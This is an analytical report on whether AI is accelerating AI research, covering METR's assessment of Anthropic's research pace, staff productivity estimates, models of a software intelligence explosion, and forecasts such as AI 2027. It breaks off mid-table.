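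The figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the 1.9 reflects that error rather than an acceleration.

### What 1.9 would mean for efficiency

If each AECI point represents the same multiple of effective compute, a growth rate 1.9 times as high means that the logarithm of effective compute has been growing 1.9 times as fast. This is a bigger change than it sounds, because the factor by which effective compute grows each year is raised to the power of 1.9.

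At the industry-wide rates given earlier, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If the logarithm of effective compute grew 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would grow 15^1.9, or about 172-fold, a year. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster than fivefold a year, so algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 34-fold. Its doubling time would have fallen from 7.6 months to 2.4.

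These are not Anthropic's figures, which can't be calculated without the split between compute, data and algorithms that Anthropic redacted. But in general, if compute grows at its old rate, methods have to speed up by more than overall progress does. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress requires methods to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in this project and did not see the unredacted report.

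The calculation also depends on AECI points being equally hard to gain all the way up the scale. If newer points are easier to gain, the 34-fold figure is too high.

### How METR credited AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, an 80% share means that without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times what it was before.

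Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this judgement. In the public part of the case, METR argues largely by elimination. It had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research gets harder as the easy improvements run out and because progress depends on compute. METR wrote that overcoming both would take a remarkable increase in some other input. Growth in training compute had not sped up, but the use of AI in research had grown enormously, and staff reports in interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. Other causes remain possible, such as extra hiring, which Xataka mentions.

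The 80% applies only to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster growth began. The date of the bend in the AECI line is therefore poor evidence that AI caused it.

Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that this would soon change. It found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in that finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

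### Staff reports of twelvefold productivity

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's strongest internal model in October estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress.

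AI can speed up a researcher's work much more than it speeds up the whole project. Suppose a researcher's work takes up half of a project's time and waiting for experiments to run takes up the other half. If AI makes the researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes 54% of the original time, which is less than twice as fast.

Cotra instead starts from the company's pace and estimates the productivity it would require. If researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally, making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so sustaining it takes even more. Cotra's estimate is perhaps tenfold, close to what the staff reported. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain and assumes from the start that AI caused the doubling. The agreement shows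 that the two claims are compatible but adds little evidence for either.

In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its own research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic had by then reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discussed what this could mean. One straightforward interpretation is that Anthropic would do just as well without any AI if each technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood thought a gain of that kind was very unlikely.

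Counting output is also an unreliable way to measure research speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

An alternative to surveys is a controlled experiment that randomly assigns whether a developer may use AI on each task. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that AI made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. When it tried again with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, conclude that the new data are unreliable and probably understate the benefit, since the developers who gain most from AI are likely to stay away. METR also could not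 properly measure time for developers who ran several AI agents at once. Since surveys probably overstate the benefit, the true figure could lie almost anywhere between the survey and experimental estimates.

### A slow baseline, or more resources

Acceleration here is the ratio of the later growth rate to the earlier one, so an unusually slow earlier period makes it look larger. METR lists this as a limitation of its analysis, noting that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. For example, if an index rose 10 points a year before a change and 19 points a year after it, the measured acceleration is 1.9-fold. If the normal pace for such a company was 13 points a year, the acceleration relative to that pace is about 1.5-fold.

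The baseline also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for AI "dramatically" accelerating progress. As Cotra describes it, crossing the threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has crossed it. Someone who thinks progress was slow from March 2024 to October 2025 has reason to disagree.

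Naam suggests in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the earlier scores might mislead because much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with rivals. A company that is behind can learn from methods others have already proved, so it may improve quickly for a while without making discoveries any faster. METR's lower figure for all developers fits this explanation. But catching up should stop helping once a company reaches the frontier, and Sam McCandlish has said that some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced it. Catching up therefore explains the pace in late 2025 better than the pace in October 2026.

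The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano make a different objection. In Naam's summary, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much AI contributed. METR's answer covers only part of this objection. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies' spending on compute for testing ideas could have risen faster without showing up in the training figures.

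Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, works through that possibility with a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI raises effective labour 12-fold and compute for experiments stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 12^0.55, or about 3.9. But faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives AI a share of 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share falls below half, and says this does not depend on the exact formula.

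The argument is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, not on records of what it did. The dispute is also partly about causes, since if Anthropic bought more compute for experiments only because AI had given its researchers more to test, one could fairly credit AI with the combined effect of AI and the extra compute. Separating the two effects matters more for prediction, because a company can keep using better models but may not be able to keep increasing its spending on experiments at the same rate.

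METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, since the AECI consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers. It is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work. METR also says its estimate could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, further automation could speed up research more, and AECI growth has at times understated the growth in real-world effects.

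### Anthropic's response

McCandlish replied on the day METR published. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to quantify. He concedes that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

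An earlier Anthropic report disclosed less in its public version than in its private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

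METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accompanied the main assessment. In it, METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The OpenAI and Google task records

In September 2026, OpenAI published its models' monthly success rates on tasks of various lengths inside the company, covering January to July. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, but for only one period. In November, OpenAI extended its series and revised its method.

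By Naam's reading of these records, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam raised the OpenAI figure above the one the company reports to allow for failures not really caused by the model, such as those due to ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and broken tools. The adjustment applies only to OpenAI, so the two companies are hard to compare.

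Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's time horizon at 80% success, counting five points as one doubling. The resulting benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as the tasks in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios imply horizons of nearly nine hours and a little over six hours, respectively.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
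| Task length at 80% success, company records | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Gap from benchmark-based estimate | 33× | 41× |
| Implied benchmark horizon | 8.8 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Gap left if experts are 10 times as fast | 3.3× | 4.1× |

Those horizons are estimates from a rule of thumb, but the gap does not depend on them. METR measured an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model from another company. Even that is about 15 times as long as OpenAI's 16 minutes.

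The last row of the table shows how much of the gap a difference in units could explain. METR times its tasks with generally skilled professionals, and an expert who already knows the field might finish up to ten times as fast. A job that counts as 160 minutes on METR's scale could therefore take an OpenAI researcher 16. Naam acknowledges this and adds that METR and the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, both expected some gap between benchmark times and real ones. He replies that the gap is well over tenfold. That is true, but a tenfold correction would still account for most of it on a logarithmic scale.

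The remainder may come from real work being messier than benchmark tasks. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can score, so they favour clear instructions and a definite end, while researchers' requests often depend on things that nobody has written down. In METR's newer measurements from November, models were weaker where success depends on judgement, which fits this explanation.

### Whether the gap is growing

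A constant 33-fold gap between time horizons on benchmarks and on real work would matter less to forecasters than its size suggests, because it amounts to about five doublings. If both horizons doubled every 89 days, METR's fastest recent estimate, the horizon on real work would reach any given length about 15 months after the benchmark horizon did.

Naam also makes the more damaging claim that the gap is widening. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would have predicted. If that continued, the delay would lengthen every year, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate from a benchmark doubling time.

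Four months is a short record, however, and OpenAI's tasks may change over that time. People tend to give better models harder work, so a 15-minute request in October may be more difficult than one in June. If so, the success rate would understate how much the models improved. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but its results are therefore weak evidence about work unlike those tasks.

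Neither measure gives the speed of research. A researcher can give models many short tasks at once and discard the failures, so models that are reliable for only 16 minutes could still double a company's pace. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI working mainly as an assistant. The idea that models are close to running long research projects unattended fits less well, because such projects depend more on reliability over many steps. Comparing both measures at one company would help, but Naam notes that Anthropic has not published task data as detailed as OpenAI's.

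## Whether automated research would speed up efficiency gains

The efficiency trends described so far come mostly from years when people did the research. If AI takes over that work, efficiency gains could lead to further gains, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the software further. A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that accelerates because of this loop while the stock of chips stays fixed.

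The AI workforce could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of about ten. This assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

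### The standard model

Most analyses adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Applied to AI, it says that efficiency A grows at this rate:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort and c is a constant. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the two exponents. λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work ("stepping on toes"). If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6). β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by 29% unless research effort grows.

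The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Once AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of running models doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. R therefore grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, so doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

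Suppose the first doubling takes eight months and β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. The intervals form a geometric series that sums to 8/(1 − 0.933), or about 119 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about ten years. If λ is 0.4, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last and the series has no finite sum.

| | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
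|---|---|---|---|
| 5th doubling | 6.1 months | 8 months | 10.6 months |
| 10th doubling | 4.3 months | 8 months | 14.9 months |
| 20th doubling | 2.1 months | 8 months | 29.9 months |
| Time for first 10 | 5.0 years | 6.7 years | 9.3 years |
| Time for first 20 | 7.5 years | 13.3 years | 27.9 years |

Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite after ten years. Physical limits would eventually push r below 1, and Ord points out that each pass through the loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, progress can still outpace any exponential, but it can't reach infinity in finite time. Frontier training runs can currently take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model through repeated post-training.

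The table assumes that progress starts at today's pace, but full automation would probably also cause a sudden jump in that pace. If research effort grew 100-fold at once, even a λ of 0.4 would make progress 6.3 times as fast. The first doubling would take 1.3 months and the first ten about 18 months, with each slower than the last. Progress could therefore be very fast for several years even if r is below 1, although it could not keep accelerating.

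### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. For example, if both triple every year, r is 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, first argued in 2025 that AI software had improved faster than research effort had grown. It measured effort by the number of human researchers.

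In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) counted published papers instead. Their central estimates of r for three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include values well below 1.

Chan and colleagues average the values for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

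That λ is hard to accept because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas in Jones's model duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years, so an estimate of r alone isn't enough to predict how quickly an explosion would unfold. That speed-up would also require a nearly millionfold gain in efficiency, compared with about 360-fold in the original calculation, so progress would be more likely to hit a physical limit first.

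The data behind r are also weak. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think including academic research, which has grown more slowly than company research, could raise r. They also had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume steady progress.

The equation may not apply to automated research, because economists developed it for economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and an AI workforce could grow by orders of magnitude. Most versions also represent progress as an increase in the number of researchers rather than in their ability, but Ho and Whitfill note that infinite copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little.

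Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments are now the best way to make progress on the question. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, testing whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from data. They doubt that these experiments would settle the debate, partly because testing at frontier scale requires an equally large budget.

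*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, is more pessimistic about what experiments can show. It argues that those run in the next year or two would probably use models that can't yet do all of the research. Returns from these models would diminish, so the results could make an intelligence explosion look impossible even if a fully capable model could cause one.

### Compute for experiments

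AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips barely grows. Ho and Whitfill estimated the effect of this limit on research returns, using OpenAI's growth after November 2022. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while efficiency grew threefold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, these figures give an r of about 0.96. With compute fixed, only the remaining third, staff, can grow, so the effective return falls to about 0.32. The same correction reduces their paper-based estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6, all below the threshold.

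This correction assumes that extra labour always helps by the same proportion, however scarce compute becomes. Another common formula allows for stricter limits:

research output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labour, K is compute, and both start at 1. If ρ is −0.2, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and output cannot exceed (½)^(−5), or 32 times its starting value. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* likewise gives a maximum speed-up of about 30-fold for this ρ, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI. This cap would prevent indefinite acceleration, but at the maximum speed-up, a year of progress at today's pace would take only about 12 days.

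The real value of ρ is unknown. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on whether experiments must grow with frontier training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible.

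Better training methods make experiments and frontier runs more efficient by the same proportion, so they would not remove this limit by themselves. To overcome it, AI researchers would have to learn more from small experiments. People already extrapolate from very small training runs, so some improvement seems likely, but nobody has shown that it would be enough.

### Dividing the work

The standard model allows arbitrarily fast progress given enough researchers. Trammell (2026) calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a July report for Epoch AI. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing.

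Trammell proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and coordinating their work. If that technology keeps up with the growing workforce, the standard result still holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology overall, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but not keep it rising indefinitely.

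Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share experiment logs without a training period. Trammell accepts that this could cause a large one-time jump but argues that a limit would remain. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but many steps within each experiment have to run in order. Copies of one model also tend to share biases, although developers could train them to think less alike.

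Tests of current agents suggest that the limit already matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up NanoGPT training. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents solve many problems faster but help little with the hardest ones.

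Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI excels at, where persistence yields many easy gains. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The comparison is weakest for research that depends on long experiments, since a computer can check a proof without training a new model.

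Trammell suggests a more direct test. Researchers could give growing numbers of agents the same NanoGPT problem for a fixed period and see at what number additional agents start duplicating work. Repeating this with better coordination tools would show how quickly that number can rise.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The standard model already includes diminishing returns through β, so reducing r again just because ideas are getting harder to find would count the same effect twice. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find in AI research. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the worked cases above, β is 0.5 both when progress accelerates and when it slows.

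A stronger objection is that returns could fall much faster once AI has made the improvements it is well suited to making. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests that agents can cheaply improve prompts and the software around a model because they can test changes quickly. Pre-training is harder to improve because testing whether a change works at scale takes longer and costs more.

Cunningham and colleagues show how this could cause a short period of faster growth. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step eventually needs no compute, total efficiency only doubles. Some improvements, such as hardware optimisations, also have a natural limit.

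Smarter researchers might offset some of these losses. Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, so gains in capability could increase research effort by more than the standard model assumes. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* finds that progress in one area of research can also compensate for diminishing returns in another, and that higher economic output can pay for more research. These wider feedback loops could support faster growth for longer, but any that depend on new chips would be slower than a loop in software alone.

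### Innovations that depend on scale

Published estimates of r come from years when training compute grew rapidly. The retraining experiments showed that part of the measured efficiency gain depended on that growth, so that part would not continue on a fixed stock of chips. The estimates are therefore too high.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts this but argues that the size of the error depends on how often companies measure progress. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and newer methods in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the usual calculation gives a 3.3-fold efficiency gain.

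To find the gain on fixed chips, the company should also train a smaller model with its 2026 methods and the original 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the relevant gain is only 2.5-fold.

With these invented figures, the correction reduces the logarithmic growth rate by 24%. An estimated r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, which would change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. If the company instead compared its methods every three months, compute would grow only about 1.3-fold between comparisons, and the error would be roughly a quarter as large. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, so he considers the effect small.

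The argument may hold for companies' internal figures, but the companies have not published the data needed to check it. It is a much weaker defense of the existing estimates of r, which use efficiency trends fitted over many years when compute grew fast.

Another reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at the scale those chips allow, as some academic laboratories do now. This seems plausible, but nobody knows how fast such progress would be.

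### Naam's estimate of the current loop

Estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research. People still do part of it, so the loop is weaker now. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimated that today's loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining.

Cunningham and colleagues propose checking this by multiplying three quantities: the return to research, the extra research effort from each ECI point, and the ECI points gained from better efficiency. The product is the strength of the feedback. They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and estimate that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points. For the strength to reach 1, each ECI point must therefore increase research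 effort by about 15% (1/6.5).

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain for Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, which gives a strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold.

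| Basis of estimate | Loop strength | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation, r from paper counts | 1.2–1.9 | none |
| The same, with fixed compute | 0.4–0.6 | 1.6–2.5× |
| Full automation, OpenAI inputs, fixed compute | 0.32 | 3.1× |
| Recent AI use, fourfold productivity gain | 0.56 | 1.8× |
| Recent AI use, 1.4–2-fold gain | 0.14–0.28 | 3.6–7.3× |
| Naam | 0.1–0.2 | 5–10× |

The row for a 1.4-fold to 2-fold gain applies the survey figures to the same 16 points. By this method, Naam's range implies that AI increased research effort only 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold over that period. That is believable, since reported gains in individual productivity usually overstate the effect on research as a whole, but the range is towards the pessimistic end of the estimates consistent with the evidence.

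The loop is also unlikely to stay at its average strength. The 15% condition requires research effort to double every 4.5 ECI points, or about every four months at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Anthropic's staff polls showed productivity doubling within a few months, though they are weak evidence. In July, OpenAI said the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

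Naam relies partly on evidence that AI still needs close supervision, including an Anthropic chart that showed no research tasks completed fully autonomously. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic data in which the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These findings are compatible because people may still set the direction of work that AI otherwise does alone. However, with such a rapid rise, an average over the past two years is a poor predictor of the next two. Naam also saw no sign in September that overall progress was accelerating, but in November METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled.

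In a July 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that the most uncertain part of the calculation is how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models.

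## How forecasters turn the trends into dates

Most forecasters who start from efficiency trends project how fast effective compute will grow, assume how much of it a milestone such as a SAR will need, and then allow for AI speeding up its own development. The studies described so far provide some evidence about the growth rate, but the amount needed is largely a guess because nobody has yet built such an AI.

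### An example with an unknown threshold

Suppose training compute grows by a factor of c each year, algorithmic progress adds a factor of a, and the milestone needs M times today's effective compute. If nothing else changes, the wait is:

years = ln M / ln(c × a)

With c set at 4, the formula gives these waits in years:

| Effective compute needed | Algorithmic progress 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year |
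|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand times today's | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| A million times | 5.6 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| A billion times | 8.3 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The date a forecast gives for superintelligence depends on the assumed threshold, meaning how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) must grow first. Suppose training compute grows 4× a year. For a million-fold threshold, raising algorithmic progress from 3× to 16× a year brings the date forward by a little over two years. With algorithmic progress at 3× a year, raising the threshold from a thousand-fold to a billion-fold delays the date by about five and a half years. Because the threshold is unknown and can matter more than the rate of algorithmic progress, even a perfect measurement of that rate would leave the date very uncertain.

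The forecast date moves earlier if AI speeds up algorithmic progress. Suppose that once effective compute has risen a thousandfold, AI makes algorithmic progress twice as fast, so that efficiency improves 9× a year instead of 3×. The remaining thousandfold increase then takes 1.9 years instead of 2.8, and the full millionfold increase takes 4.7 years instead of 5.6. If AI makes algorithmic progress ten times as fast, the remaining increase takes about seven months.

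### Counting orders of magnitude

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain and when developers could afford it. Her median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra came close on spending and chip prices but put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was about 200%. Cotra had acknowledged doing very little research on that input. Alexander takes from Epoch AI the figure that compute grows 3.6-fold a year. At that pace, a million-fold increase in effective compute takes just under six years if algorithmic progress is 200% a year, and about nine if it is 30%.

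Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model used a similar threshold and originally gave a date of 2040 for AGI. With newer figures for compute and algorithmic progress, it gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized a simpler version of the method in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated from data that training compute and algorithms each added about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year. He expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that could use tools. He set the threshold by analogy with past progress. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, models had gone from roughly a preschooler's abilities to those of a good high-school student, and he thought another jump of that size by 2027 could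 plausibly produce an AI able to do an AI researcher's job. Automated researchers might then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden convert orders of magnitude into years in the same way. They guess that AI software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after AI automates the research. At the recent pace of tenfold growth a year, that would take 6 to 16 years, but they expect automated research to go about eight times as fast at first.

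### AI 2027 and its accelerating curve

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. Its members considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of the forecasts behind the story, used METR's time horizon instead of effective compute to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. It defined a superhuman coder as an AI system that a company could run, using 5% of its computing budget, as 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured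 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Lifland's threshold is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes, and Jurkovic's is about ten.

A second forecast started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and added time for skills that the tasks don't test, such as handling large codebases and working without outside feedback. Lifland's central guesses for the added time total about three and a half years at the 2024 pace of progress, while those of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch total more than six. Lifland's median from this method was 2028, and FutureSearch's was 2032.

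Critics of the time-horizon forecast objected most to the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave this curve a 45% chance and constant doubling times another 45%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028 whatever its starting length. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach Lifland's ten-year threshold, before any feedback from automation.

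| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

A model that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would be useless, but the accelerating curve places it just eight months behind. When one reader ran the published code with that starting point, the most likely arrival date was still 2026. The median moved to 2035 because more than half of the simulated futures used other curves. The accelerating curve therefore produced early dates almost regardless of the data, but the forecast as a whole did not.

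The forecasters conceded several points, including that a graph they had circulated did not show a typical run of their model. Lifland later replaced the fixed 10% with a range. After revisions in May 2025, his medians from the two methods moved from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. The forecasters also found a coding error that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. In their example, AI should have made progress 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. The error changed the median by about nine months.

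The AI Futures Project still defends an accelerating curve. It argues that some future AI will outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. This is a good reason to expect the trend to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or how sharp it will be, and the forecast date depends heavily on both. With Kokotajlo's parameters in December 2025, switching to a pure exponential delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024 brought the exponential forecast forward to 2030.

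### The AI Futures Model

The project's next model, released in December 2025, uses effective compute again. In this model, software efficiency grows with research effort, which includes human and AI labor and compute for experiments. A forecaster sets the threshold for an Automated Coder by choosing the time horizon it would need and extending METR's trend to find the corresponding effective compute.

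After that milestone, the forecast depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has research taste equal to the best human researcher's. The model then simulates how quickly a SAR improves itself, using the same kind of feedback and diminishing returns described in the previous section.

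The new model gave much later dates. With Lifland's central parameters, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributes the five-year delay to these changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
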